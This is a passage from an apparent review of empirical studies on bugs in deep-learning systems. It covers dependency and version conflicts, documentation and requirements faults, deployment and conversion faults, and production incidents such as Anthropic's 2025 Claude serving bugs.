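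Deep-learning compilers differ from ordinary compilers more in how they are tested than in what causes their bugs. Losing track of two names for the same memory, for example, is a familiar problem in ordinary compilers. But testers of ordinary compilers can often require exactly the same output before and after optimisation. Deep-learning compilers change the order of calculations, which alters rounding, so testers have to accept small differences. Mu and colleagues, for example, accepted differences of up to 10⁻⁴ between frameworks when they chose their original models. Testers can miss a numerical bug whose effect falls within such a margin until a later operation magnifies it.

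*Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) reports 15 crashes and 10 silent errors in TVM, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime. It gives the example of a program that applies softmax, adds up the resulting probabilities and rounds the sum down to a whole number. Mathematically, the sum is always 1, and torch.compile replaces it with that constant. In the uncompiled program, limited precision can make the sum fall just below 1, which rounds down to 0. The compiled answer is mathematically correct, but it counts as a wrong result because the compiler's task is to reproduce what the original program computes.

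## Dependencies, package requirements and documentation as causes of bugs

Early classifications of deep-learning bugs include few cases where a correct program fails because it runs on the wrong version of a dependency, mainly because the researchers filtered out posts by keyword. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the first 500 results of a Stack Overflow search that excluded posts containing "how", "install" or "build". Humbatova and colleagues excluded posts only if those words appeared in the title. Zhang and colleagues also treated the execution environment as a separate source of defects and left it out of their study.

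A question titled "ImportError after upgrading CUDA" would have passed the title filter, but the search filter would probably have dropped it if its text included the word "install". A version problem that passed either filter could still be excluded during labelling, because Humbatova and colleagues set aside API changes and other faults they considered generic. Low counts in these studies are therefore not evidence that version problems are rare. API changes still topped Zhang and colleagues' list, probably because a renamed function is visible in the program's own code, where they were looking.

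### From the program down to the graphics card

When a program trains a network on an Nvidia graphics card, it calls a function in a framework such as TensorFlow. The framework calls cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, which relies on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on its cards. CUDA passes the work to the driver, the software that controls the card. Each component works only with certain versions of the others.

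Changing any part of this chain can break it. The official build of TensorFlow 2.0 required CUDA 10.0, so a developer with CUDA 10.1 had to rebuild TensorFlow from source. The card must be compatible too. Nvidia gives each generation of cards a "compute capability", a number that indicates which features the chip supports. Huang and colleagues describe a developer who had installed a pre-release of TensorFlow 1.2 and CUDA 8, but whose card had compute capability 2.1. TensorFlow needed at least 3.0 and did not recognise the card, and the developer could not have fixed this by changing their own program.

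A conflict between two libraries shows how far the error message can be from the cause. The case comes from Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility Issues in Deep Learning Systems*. A developer had Keras 2.1.3 and TensorFlow 1.2.1, and the conflict arose as follows:

1. The program added a LeakyReLU layer, an activation function that lets a small part of each negative value through.
2. Keras translated this into a call to TensorFlow's function "leaky_relu".
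3. TensorFlow 1.2.1 had no such function, because its developers added it in version 1.4.
4. The program crashed. The error trace began at line 84 of the developer's file and ended at line 2918 of a file belonging to Keras.

The obvious fix is to install TensorFlow 1.4 or later, though an older Keras that does not call the missing function should also work. Wang and colleagues found that developers resolved most conflicts between libraries by changing a version. The developer's line and the line in Keras were both correct. Zhang and colleagues' definition of an API change does not fit this bug, because it covers programs that a newer TensorFlow rejects, and here TensorFlow was too old. Islam and colleagues' category for incompatibility between libraries fits better.

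### What the dependency studies counted

Huang and colleagues looked for the bugs that the earlier filters had excluded. They read 3,814 Stack Overflow posts and 1,763 GitHub issues that mentioned version numbers, and found dependency bugs in 326 of the posts (8.5%) and 120 of the issues (6.8%). These percentages are not shares of all deep-learning bugs, because many posts and issues contain no bug and the researchers had discarded any that didn't mention version numbers.

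| Root cause | Bugs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible software version | 312 | 70.0% | The installed library lacks a function that its developers added later |
| Buggy software version | 53 | 11.9% | A model failed in TensorFlow 1.5 but worked in 1.4 and 1.6 |
| Unsuccessful installation | 37 | 8.3% | A file was missing because the developer had not installed cuDNN |
| Mismatched software | 29 | 6.5% | The developer combined TensorFlow 2.0 with the separate Keras library, which did not support it |
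| Mismatched hardware | 13 | 2.9% | TensorFlow 1.6 needed processor instructions that an older chip lacked |
| Disabled operating-system privilege | 2 | 0.4% | A macOS security feature blocked a path setting |

The 70% is probably somewhat too high for dependency bugs in general, because people are more likely to give version numbers when they suspect a version problem.

Developers introduced 90.8% of the bugs while setting up the environment, but only 37.7% became visible at that stage. Another 51.8% appeared during development, when developers would naturally suspect the code they had just written. About half of the bugs (50.7%) looked like ordinary programming errors, such as a missing module or an argument of the wrong type. The driver layer, which includes CUDA and cuDNN, was a source of 94 bugs, but only 14 became visible there. In 60 cases, a problem with CUDA or cuDNN showed up in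 TensorFlow. Only 74 of the 446 questions and reports included a guess about which component was responsible.

Fixes can also be misleading about a bug's cause. Upgrading was part of the fix for 188 bugs and downgrading for 122, but in 62 cases developers changed the application's code even though it had not caused the problem. Most of these changes adapted a call to a library's new interface. Zhang and colleagues infer root causes from fixes, so under their method several of the 62 would count as mistakes in the program.

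Wang and colleagues studied the same problem in Stack Overflow questions about five frameworks. They searched for 12 keywords and classified 352 compatibility issues. API incompatibility caused 192 of them (54.5%), either between the program and a library (115) or between two libraries (77). Another 108 involved one component that did not support another, and in the remaining 52 a library had been compiled for a different version from the one present when the program ran. Developers tended to change the library's version when the program was too new for the installed library, and to change the code when the library was too new for the program.

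Wang and colleagues report that 91% of the issues broke the installation or the program, and that only three (1%) caused unexpected behaviour. But their search keywords included "typeerror", "importerror", "runtimeerror" and "exception", which strongly favoured problems with an error message. A program that ran normally but gave wrong results would have been hard to find this way.

A more recent study found many more dependency problems of that kind. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, classified 705 failures that people had reported when running or fine-tuning the language models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen on their own machines. The reports date from before 23 April 2025. Problems with the environment and infrastructure caused 320 failures (45%), and 229 of these, or 32% of all failures, came from dependencies and incompatibilities. The three studies differ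 sharply in how often such problems led to something other than a crash:

| Study | Problems | Wrong behaviour or output | Slow or excessive use of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 446 | 5% | 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 352 | 1% | 8% |
| Yu and colleagues | 229 | 29% | 4% |

Part of the difference comes from the search terms, since Yu and colleagues also searched for words such as "incorrect" and "unexpected". Part comes from the software, because a language model that relies on a slightly wrong library may keep producing text that is garbled or repetitive. In one case, a model's updated tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads, was no longer compatible with the inference engine vLLM, and the output was malformed. In another, a faulty library in a ready-made container made a model generate text six to seven times more slowly. Yu and colleagues describe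 wrong output as a distinctive sign of tokenizer defects, but in their table they attribute 67 such failures to dependencies and 41 to defects in the tokenizer and text processing. Garbled output is therefore also a reason to check the installed versions.

Yu and colleagues' data can't establish their further conclusion that dependency problems have grown explosively since the earlier deep-learning studies. One of the two studies they cite for the comparison, by Chen and colleagues, counted bugs that developers had fixed inside four frameworks. People who report problems to a model's repository are mostly trying to get a finished model to run, so versions and settings account for much of what can go wrong. The 32% still usefully describes what those users face.

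Other recent studies support the point that these problems are common, but don't give comparable rates. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) lists 118 difficulties that developers who reuse trained models had with the software environment, including 42 incompatibilities and 21 problems with installing and managing packages. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) attributes 98 bugs, roughly a tenth of its sample, to incompatible versions. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) divides bugs in language-model libraries into 14 causes, three of which concern dependencies. The first covers version conflicts between a library and its dependencies, the second covers the hardware and system environment, and the third covers missing imports, incompatible version combinations and dependency conflicts. The first and third overlap so much that the Keras and TensorFlow conflict could go under either.

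### Two meanings of "requirement"

In Python projects, a package requirement names a library and usually the versions the program accepts. Developers often list these requirements in a file called requirements.txt for an installer to read. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 repositories for language models and found such a list, or the equivalent in a setup file, in only 30. The lists had 11.9 entries on average, while the code typically imported about 39 packages. Some of those packages come with Python and need no entry, and installing one library often installs others, so the difference doesn't mean that 27 entries were missing. But anyone who wants to run a model from one of the other 22 repositories has to work out the packages and versions from the code or from written instructions.

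A wrong entry in a requirements file is a bug in the ordinary sense, because the installer acts on it. A missing file is harder to classify. The program may run correctly on its author's machine for years, then fail when somebody installs current versions of its dependencies on another machine. The missing file is then the root cause of a failure that testing the original installation could not have revealed.

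Exact version numbers are not a complete solution either. Liu and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the models with a dependency list included at least one version with a known security vulnerability. A vulnerable library may work well with the other packages, so this is a different problem from a version conflict. But a developer who specifies exact versions to avoid conflicts also keeps any security holes in them until somebody changes the file. Only 17.3% of the repositories had accepted any code change related to a vulnerability.

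The other kind of requirement states what the system must do, for instance that a speech recogniser must work in a noisy room. Beizer's scheme and the NASA inspection records treat mistakes in these statements as defects, but the deep-learning schemes described so far have no such category. The closest match in the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues is a badly chosen performance metric, which falls under validation and testing. The interviewee's model that did well on only one class would have met a requirement that asked only for high overall accuracy, if most of the data belonged to that class.

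Without a stated requirement, it can be unclear whether something is a bug. Pepe, Zampetti and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Deep Learning Systems*, studied comments in which developers admit to a shortcoming in their own code. They distinguish these admissions from bugs, which they define as unintentional errors. In the project Alpa, a developer noted the need to "add support for CUDA input tensor", because part of the program couldn't handle data on a graphics card. The omission was a bug if Alpa's users had been promised that this would work, even though the developer knew about it, and otherwise it was an unfinished feature.

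A wrong specification is best treated as a possible root cause, because developers can follow it exactly and still build a system that fails its users. A missing specification causes a bug only when someone makes a wrong assumption in its place, and many teams presumably guess right. Bug studies cannot easily measure how often either happens, because code changes and accepted answers usually show what a developer altered but seldom what users needed.

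### Documentation as a cause and as a defect

Counts of documentation defects and counts of bugs caused by documentation measure different things, because a defective page may never cause a bug in anyone's program and a reader can still end up with a broken program after reading a correct one. Documentation defects made up 3.6% of Mu and colleagues' framework reports, whereas wrong documentation caused at most 1% of the bugs in Islam and colleagues' Stack Overflow data for every library except Caffe.

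The second figure is probably too low, because researchers usually stop tracing a bug when they reach a mistake in the code. The category of API misuse, for example, includes both users who ignored clear documentation and users who had none to read. Documentation is not among Huang and colleagues' six causes, so a bug caused by an incorrect table of compatible versions would be attributed to an incompatible version.

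Correct documentation can also mislead if it describes a different version of a library from the one installed. In another case from Wang and colleagues, a program crashed because it passed the keyword "labels" to a TensorFlow loss function, which accepted that keyword only from version 1.0, and the installed version was older. A developer who copied the call from the newer documentation would get this error.

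The best evidence on version constraints suggests that the documentation often has the answer but developers don't find it. Huang and colleagues could identify which sources had helped to fix 137 bugs, and documentation had helped with 76, more than any other source. The constraints are scattered across several vendors' websites, so a developer with a TensorFlow error may need a page about CUDA. Huang and colleagues spent three days collecting 588 constraints by hand from the installation guides of TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras. They used them in a prototype that checks an installation and suggests compatible versions. Eight volunteers took 963 seconds on average to fix a bug by hand, compared with 109 seconds for the prototype. The comparison covered only eight bugs, all of which the researchers already knew the prototype could fix, but it does show how much time people lose looking up published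 facts.

*DepRadar* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that release notes for deep-learning libraries are often as vague as "fix stability" and leave out the affected modules and the conditions that trigger a defect. One of its examples is a wrong default value in the Transformers library, which could make a model's attention calculations numerically unstable on Huawei's Ascend chips. OpenEMMA, an open-source project for autonomous driving, used the library in a way that triggers the defect, and its developers did not know. The bug was in the library's code, but vague notes make it more likely that users will keep running a faulty version after a fix is available.

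Gao and colleagues responded with a tool that analyzes the code changes themselves and checks whether a program meets the conditions that trigger the bug. In a test on 122 programs, it found 90% of the affected ones, and 80% of its warnings were correct. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of bugs in language-model agents, recommends the simpler measure of having library maintainers list changes in the versions their library depends on alongside its new features.

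### Ordinary causes in a deep stack

Humbatova and colleagues left out API changes because they are not specific to deep learning. The same objection applies to a separate category for version conflicts, and research on ordinary Python software supports it. *Breaking the Dependency Chaos* (2026) describes dependency conflicts as widespread among Python packages, and cites 235 real cases in which even small changes to version constraints could cause new conflicts. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that when language models noted library versions within the Python code they wrote, the choice of version caused far more incompatibility failures than the code's logic did. Even in Huang and colleagues' data, only 15 of the 446 bugs (3.4%) had a kind of cause that earlier studies of other software had not reported.

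*Knowledge-Based Version Incompatibility Detection for Deep Learning* (2023) makes the common argument that the deep-learning stack makes dependency bugs harder to diagnose and repair, and there is reasonable evidence for this. In 36.3% of Huang and colleagues' cases, the cause was in one layer of the stack and the symptom in another. About a fifth of the bugs could be fixed by a combination of changes, whereas a single kind of change had been enough in earlier studies of dependency conflicts. Huang and colleagues also tried PyEGo, a tool for general Python dependencies, on 18 bugs they had reproduced. It repaired one, while their own prototype repaired eight, all involving CUDA or cuDNN. The test favoured the prototype because the researchers had designed it after studying these same bugs. However, Wang and colleagues also found in 2023 that no tool they surveyed could detect and fix conflicts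 involving CUDA or cuDNN.

Rapid change adds to the difficulty. By 2022, CUDA had gone from version 1.0 to 11.6, while the frameworks that use it and the GPUs it runs on changed on their own schedules. Developers of ordinary software can often keep up by updating regularly, but Gao and colleagues point out that an update in deep learning may require expensive retraining. A list of compatible versions doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Why Do Deep Learning Projects Differ in Compatible Framework Versions?* reports that one project can run normally on a framework version that makes another crash, even when both use the same function.

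None of this shows that the bugs are peculiar to deep learning. A weather simulation that runs on graphics cards depends on the same drivers, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no study of dependency bugs in high-performance computing to compare with their own. The objection is right about the causes, but it justifies leaving the bugs out only for some purposes. Researchers who want to test how well a tool diagnoses faulty training can reasonably exclude version conflicts. But a checklist for developers should include them, because a developer whose program crashes after adding a LeakyReLU layer doesn't yet know whether the cause is generic. The category "incompatible version" is also too broad to help that developer much, since it covers 70% of Huang and colleagues' bugs. Recording which two components conflicted, and in which layers of the deep-learning stack, would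 show the developer where to look.

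## Faults in deployment and operation

Humbatova and colleagues classified the mistakes people make while building and training a model. A model with no faults after training can still fail its users, because faults can arise when people convert it, install it on a server or phone, and keep it running. The first broad studies of these deployment faults appeared in 2020 and 2021.

### From a saved file to an answer

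A trained model starts out as a file that contains the network's structure and weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study on Challenges in Deploying Deep Learning Based Software*, describe how developers get such a file to run on servers, on phones and in browsers. The main steps, with typical faults, are:

| Step | What can go wrong | What people notice |
|---|---|---|
| Export to a format for serving | The developer gives the wrong name for an input or output tensor | An error during export or loading |
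| Conversion to another format | The new format lacks an operation, or the converter translates it wrongly | Conversion stops, or the model's predictions change |
| Compression | Wrong settings | The file does not shrink, or accuracy falls too far |
| Loading | The program looks in the wrong place or has an incompatible library | The feature does not start |
| Serving | The program prepares the input differently than in training | Wrong answers without an error message |
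| Monitoring | Operators track errors and speed but not the quality of answers | Users complain while the system looks healthy |
| Updating | The new version is worse or does not fit the rest of the system | Answers change from one day to the next |

Quantisation, a common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits. If all the weights lie between −1 and 1, an 8-bit version can store each one as a whole number from −127 to 127 and divide it by 127 when needed. A weight of 0.3 becomes 38, which stands for 0.2992. The weights then take up a quarter of the space they did at 32 bits, but the rounding shifts the model's outputs slightly.

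Input preparation is easy to get wrong because developers often keep it outside the model. For example, a Python training program might scale pixel values to between 0 and 1. The developer of an Android app that uses the model then has to write that step again, perhaps in Java. If they forget, the model receives values up to 255 and gives poor answers, even though the model itself is correct.

### What developers ask about

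Chen and colleagues searched Stack Overflow posts written before December 2019 and found 3,023 questions about deployment. They read 769 of them and dropped 58 as irrelevant and 130 because they couldn't identify the underlying difficulty. They sorted the remaining 581 into 72 leaf categories, placing two questions in two categories each. The table shows how common the main difficulties were on each platform. A dash means the platform had no such category.

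| Difficulty | Server or cloud | Mobile | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export or conversion | 15.0% | 26.5% | 18.4% |
| Processing inputs and outputs | 19.8% | 16.9% | 18.4% |
| Setting up the environment | 19.4% | – | 19.2% |
| Integration into an app | – | 21.2% | – |
| Requests and serving | 26.5% | – | – |
| Loading the model | – | – | 24.0% |
| Speed | – | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| Updating the model | 2.6% | 3.0% | 1.6% |

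Many of these questions don't describe a bug. For example, 13.4% of those about phones asked how the whole procedure works. 29% of deployment questions had an accepted answer, compared with 37% of other deep-learning questions, and the median wait for one was 405 minutes, against 146 for the others. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that deployment is harder, but it could also mean that fewer people on the site knew the deployment tools.

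The 130 unclear questions probably include some of the most difficult faults. In 53% of these questions, the deployed model gave errors or unexpected results when it made predictions, although every earlier step had seemed to work. On a server, such a failure can come from mismatched library versions, a wrong description of the model or badly formatted input. Nobody can place a fault in a taxonomy organised by step until they know which step caused it.

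### Conversion faults

Several of the same researchers then studied confirmed faults. For *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021), Chen, Yao and colleagues collected 304 faults from 117 Stack Overflow questions and 170 GitHub reports. The faults concerned TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, which run models on Android and Apple devices. They sorted the faults by symptom into 23 categories. Of the 304 faults, 147 (48.4%) involved conversion, 110 (36.2%) inference (running the model on new input), 38 (12.5%) integration into the app, seven data preparation and two updating.

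The most common conversion fault, with 46 cases, was an operation that the mobile framework did not support. Developers fixed about a third of these by installing a newer version of the framework. Other faults arose because two reasonable choices were incompatible. One developer had a working two-class model whose single output was the probability of class 1. During conversion she listed two labels, so the converter required two outputs and stopped with a shape error. She fixed the fault by changing the model.

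A dependency bug could also appear as a shape error. When another developer reported a shape error, every commenter advised correcting the shape of the input. None of their suggestions worked, but upgrading TensorFlow solved the problem.

This taxonomy sorts faults by the stage at which developers noticed them, which is not always the stage where they arose. In 39 of the 110 inference faults, the app gave unexpected results without an error. Developers fixed nearly half of these by correcting how the app prepared inputs or read outputs, but others arose at earlier stages. One Keras model gave worse results on a phone because a conversion function in TensorFlow 1.10 was faulty. Conversion may therefore have caused a different share of faults from the 48.4% that developers noticed at that stage.

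The mobile study excluded bugs inside the frameworks. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, looked for such bugs in converters to ONNX, an exchange format for models. A developer can convert a PyTorch model to ONNX to run it with software that doesn't support PyTorch. The converter loads the model as a graph, replaces each operation with ONNX equivalents, optimises the graph, writes it to a file and checks the result. Some PyTorch operations need more than one ONNX operation to replace them. For example, PyTorch's function for finding the largest value in each row also returns the value's position, so the converter uses one ONNX operation for the value and another for the position.

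Jajal and colleagues analysed 200 closed bug reports, 100 each from the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters. Replacing operations accounted for 148 of the failures (74%). They adapted their categories from the compiler study by Shen and colleagues:

| Cause | Total | Crash | Wrong model | Other symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatibility | 57 | 47 | 7 | 3 |
| Type problem | 54 | 22 | 30 | 2 |
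| Algorithmic error | 24 | 7 | 13 | 4 |
| Shape problem | 21 | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| API misuse | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 32 | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| Total | 200 | 112 | 65 | 23 |

A converter produces a "wrong model" when it finishes without reporting an error but the converted model behaves differently from the original. Incompatibilities mostly caused crashes, whereas type problems more often produced a wrong model. A developer who only checks that conversion finishes would miss about a third of these failures.

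The researchers also converted real models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and artificial ones that combined operations in unusual ways. The converted model behaved differently from the original in 20 of 1,605 real cases (1%) and 320 of 3,544 artificial ones (9%). They counted any output difference of 10⁻⁷ or more as wrong. That is about the precision of a 32-bit number near 1, so some of these differences may be harmless rounding. The rate for real models is low, yet 32 of 54 respondents to a survey reported problems with ONNX. The two results are compatible, since a developer may convert many models. Also, only 4% of those invited answered the survey, and people who had struggled with ONNX may have been more willing to do so.

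Jajal and colleagues rejected the idea that larger updates to ONNX lead to more converter failures, because the correlation was only 0.34. But they had only about 11 data points after merging some releases and dropping others, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### Models in the browser

Browsers place additional restrictions on deep-learning software. *Towards Understanding the Faults of JavaScript-Based Deep Learning Systems* (Quan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) classified 700 faults in TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow, and in software built on it, using separate taxonomies for symptoms and root causes. Crashes made up 45% of the symptoms, failures to build or initialise the software 20%, poor performance 17%, incorrect results 16% and documentation errors 2%.

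In 55 cases the program could not reach its model or data, often because of a security rule that stops web pages from reading files on the user's disk. TensorFlow.js's documentation says it can load models from "local storage", a term it uses for a store inside the browser, but the earlier Stack Overflow study found that nearly all the questioners who had trouble with this feature were trying to open files on their own computers. When TensorFlow.js uses the graphics card through the browser interface WebGL, developers have to release memory themselves, and forgetting to do so causes a leak that can eventually stop the program. In 38 cases the results differed between devices, platforms or ways of running the calculation.

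Inference and environment setup together accounted for 71% of the faults. Conversion accounted for the fewest of any stage, which Quan and colleagues contrast with its 48% share on phones. They explain the difference by noting that developers can train models directly in JavaScript and that TensorFlow.js runs in many different environments. Those reasons are plausible, but the samples also differ. More than half of the browser reports came from TensorFlow.js's own repository and only 5% from finished web applications. The mobile study left out framework bugs and GitHub reports labelled as installation problems, so it would have excluded many of the faults that dominate the browser sample.

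### Failed jobs at Microsoft

Moving a program to another machine can also cause trouble before the model is finished. At Microsoft, developers send training and testing programs to a shared platform called Philly, which runs them as jobs on its own graphics cards. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Program Failures of Deep Learning Jobs*, classified 4,960 jobs that failed during three weeks of October 2018 because of mistakes in developers' code or scripts. They used 20 categories in four groups:

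| Group | Share of failures | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| Execution environment | 48.0% | Missing file or directory (39.4%) |
| General code error | 36.5% | Illegal argument (14.6%) |
| Specific to deep learning | 13.5% | Graphics card out of memory (8.8%) |
| Data | 2.0% | Corrupt data (1.8%) |

Most environment failures had simple causes, such as a file path that existed only on the developer's own computer, but they could waste a lot of computing time. One job ran for 40 hours on four graphics cards before failing because the path to its test images was wrong.

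This is some of the best evidence that ordinary mistakes cause much of the trouble in deep-learning work, because the researchers started from all failed jobs instead of searching for deep-learning vocabulary. It still doesn't show what share of distinct bugs are ordinary mistakes, because developers often submit the same program many times with different hyperparameters, so one wrong path could produce many failures. Developers had presumably fixed some coding errors during local testing, which would raise the share of failures caused by the environment.

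The study also covers only failures that stopped a job. One of its categories, with 24 jobs, is for a loss that becomes NaN, for example from computing 0 log 0. In the newer TensorFlow version of that bug, training continues at chance accuracy, so the job would have finished without failing and been left out of the sample. The researchers excluded wrong results because they could not know what each job should have produced, and excluded hardware and system failures as outside their subject.

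### Three bugs behind the same complaint

Anthropic blamed three bugs for Claude's worse answers in August and September 2025. The bugs occurred in a service that was already running, overlapped in time, and affected different models.

The routing error sent short requests to servers meant for long ones, according to the incident-management company Rootly. InfoQ reported that it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on 31 August. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, adds that the routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages would probably go there too.

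The other two bugs affected how Claude chose its words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every token that could come next. On 25 August, a misconfiguration of servers with Google's TPU chips began to give high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear. The compiler bug affected approximate top-k, a shortcut that finds the most probable tokens without sorting all of them. The bug sometimes caused the shortcut to drop the most probable token, and it affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

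| Bug | Symptom | Why it was hard to find | Closest older category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Worse answers for some users | Some users had repeated trouble while others had none | "Serving" in the Stack Overflow study of deployment |
| Server misconfiguration | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | It happened only occasionally and on one type of hardware | "Misconfiguration" in the four-framework study |
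| Compiler bug | Less suitable words | The text could still look plausible | Wrong code in the compiler studies |

The reasons in the third column are partly inferred from how the bugs worked. Anthropic's own explanation was that each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates.

None of the three bugs fits the 2020 taxonomy, and a 2023 test of that taxonomy found nine others that did not fit. Of the three, only the compiler bug clearly belongs in one of the older categories in the table. "Serving" covers developers' difficulties rather than a root cause, and nearly all the misconfigurations in the framework study were build failures. Someone who knew only that Claude's answers had become worse would have had to search three separate classification schemes.

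A later incident involved the software around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), three changes had made its programming tool Claude Code and two related products worse, while direct access to the models was unaffected. One change was meant to save time when users returned to an old session. The software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive (quoted in Willison, 2026).

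Anthropic's tests missed all three changes. InfoQ (2026) reports that employees were using different builds from the public, that the deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and that the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality caused by new instructions to the model. Those instructions are hard to classify as a bug, since they were ordinary text that the software passed on correctly. Outside Anthropic, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching problems first to editing code immediately. Her method worked without server access but needed a large record of normal behaviour for comparison.

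### Failure Atlas and its two axes

Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, propose a scheme for one part of the serving stack, the gateway. A gateway passes an application's requests to models from several providers, limits their number and switches providers when one fails. The scheme sorts failures by the layer where they begin and by whether they are loud or silent. A loud failure sets off ordinary monitoring, for example through an error code. A silent one reports success while damaging the content. The catalogue has five entries:

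| Layer | Loud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Network and transport | One blocking call holds up all other requests | – |
| Streaming and protocol | – | The gateway gives separate tool calls the same number, so the application merges them |
| State and session | – | Simultaneous conversations overwrite or mix their histories |
| Model behaviour | – | – |
| Governance and cost | Leaked request counter; retry storm | – |

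In the leaked counter fault, the gateway adds one to a count when a request starts and subtracts one when it ends, but skips the subtraction if the provider returns an error. After enough errors, the count reaches its limit and the gateway rejects every new request with error 429, "too many requests", although none is running. In the retry storm, 100 agents met the same brief outage and waited the same fixed time before each retry, so they all retried at once and overloaded the provider each time.

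Pandey and Singh rejected a list of symptoms because it would group failures that need different repairs. In their example, the leaked counter and the retry storm both produce error 429, but the first requires the server to clear its count and the second requires clients to wait for random lengths of time. This is a good reason not to classify by symptom alone, but their own scheme also puts both failures in the same cell. A developer has to get the repair from the written description of each entry. Recording the symptom as well would help, because the developer sees error 429 first.

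They left out severity because they think detectability almost entirely determines it. Monitoring catches loud failures, so people fix them, while silent ones persist. This reasonably explains how long failures last, but it doesn't establish how much harm they do. The leaked counter is loud, yet it can lock a customer out until somebody resets it by hand. Tambon and colleagues found silent bugs in Keras whose effects ranged from a wrong display to completely changed results. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) more usefully records severity, detectability and the number of people affected as separate attributes.

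Whether a bug is loud or silent also depends on when and where someone checks for it. The merged tool calls count as silent, but they cause an explicit error one turn later, when the application sends the damaged history back. If a monitor had checked tool calls as they arrived, the same bug would have counted as loud.

The catalogue's five entries can illustrate silent failures, but they are too few to support its main conclusion that the most severe failures are silent. Pandey and Singh also accepted only failures whose mechanism they could trace fully. This rule excludes most complaints about a model's behaviour, yet they treat the empty row for model behaviour as a finding. The entry for the blocking call also needs correction, because the main text describes a slow database query during a health check, while the appendix describes an image download and cites a different bug report.

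### When the inputs change

A deployed model can become less accurate without anyone changing the software. Suppose a bank's system reads handwritten amounts on scanned cheques, and customers start sending dim photographs taken with their phones. Bajaj includes such shifts in a failure class called "model drift", along with silent updates by a model's provider. Humbatova and colleagues define a fault as involving a human mistake during development or training, and in the bank's case there may not have been one.

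Whether there is a bug depends on what the system was supposed to do. If the bank had asked for a system that could read phone photographs, training it only on scans was a mistake, which the 2020 taxonomy classifies under training data. If nobody had expected photographs, the model still does what it was built to do, and the bank has a new requirement. In both cases, the repair is to retrain the model with photographs. Researchers who infer causes from repairs, as Zhang and colleagues did with TensorFlow programs in 2018, therefore can't tell the two cases apart. A missing monitor can be a bug in either case, if the bank had required a warning when accuracy fell.

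A provider's silent update differs from new kinds of input because someone changed the software. The update may look like a change in the world to an application's developer, but the provider can examine and reverse it. Putting both in the same class makes it harder to see that the provider can fix the problem.

Chen and colleagues note in their mobile study that a model compressed by quantisation can reasonably give different results from the original, so a difference alone doesn't prove a fault. A developer needs to decide beforehand how much accuracy loss is acceptable in the app.

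The deployment studies contain little evidence about slow declines in accuracy. Only two of the 304 mobile faults concerned updating a model, which the researchers attribute to the limited support for training on phones. The studies' sources are also better suited to problems that a developer can describe in one post. If accuracy falls over several months, the operator may retrain the model and never report a fault.

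## The 2023 test that found the old categories too narrow

Researchers who studied deployment mostly built new categories for the faults they found. Morovati and colleagues instead applied three existing classifications to bugs from maintained machine-learning systems. Most of the bugs had none of the causes listed by Islam and colleagues, and in 2023 Morovati's team concluded that the older classifications were becoming outdated. Their study is the most direct test of whether the categories need revision, but the results differed greatly among the three classifications.

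### From 447,948 repositories to 109 bugs

They searched GitHub for Python code that imports TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, then narrowed the results in several steps:

| Repositories that | Number left |
|---|---|
| Import one of the three frameworks | 447,948 |
| Have at least 10 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and two collaborators, and were active in the past year | 4,057 |
| Contain code that defines, trains or evaluates a model | 894 |
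| Are among the 100 for each framework with the most closed issues and pull requests | 300 |
| Are real machine-learning systems, judged by hand | 40 |

The researchers added the third step after a trial in which only 3 of 30 repositories were real systems. The final check excluded tutorials, programs that use a framework only to prepare data, and wrappers that extend a framework. The 40 repositories that remained include AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars, and DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser. All 40 use deep learning, although the researchers had not required it.

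These projects had 44,342 closed issues and merged pull requests, of which 8,057 had a word such as "fix" or "error" in the title or tags. The researchers sampled 386 of these, taking more from projects that had more. They read the sample and found that 158 (40.9%) were users' questions, bot messages, or problems that nobody could reproduce or nobody had fixed, rather than real bugs. The other 228 were 109 ML bugs and 119 other bugs.

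The 2023 study defines an ML bug as one that affects how the ML component works, even if the faulty code is elsewhere. In one case, a fault in a server's output channel broke a chatbot's interactive learning. Three people who applied this definition to the first 40 reports agreed with a kappa of only 0.448, but after two meetings they reached 0.896 on the same reports.

The study's best-known result is that ML bugs make up 47.8% of the real bugs. That average hides large differences between the frameworks:

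| Framework | ML bugs | Other bugs | Share of ML bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 18 | 41 | 31% |
| Keras | 8 | 46 | 15% |
| PyTorch | 83 | 32 | 72% |
| Total | 109 | 119 | 48% |

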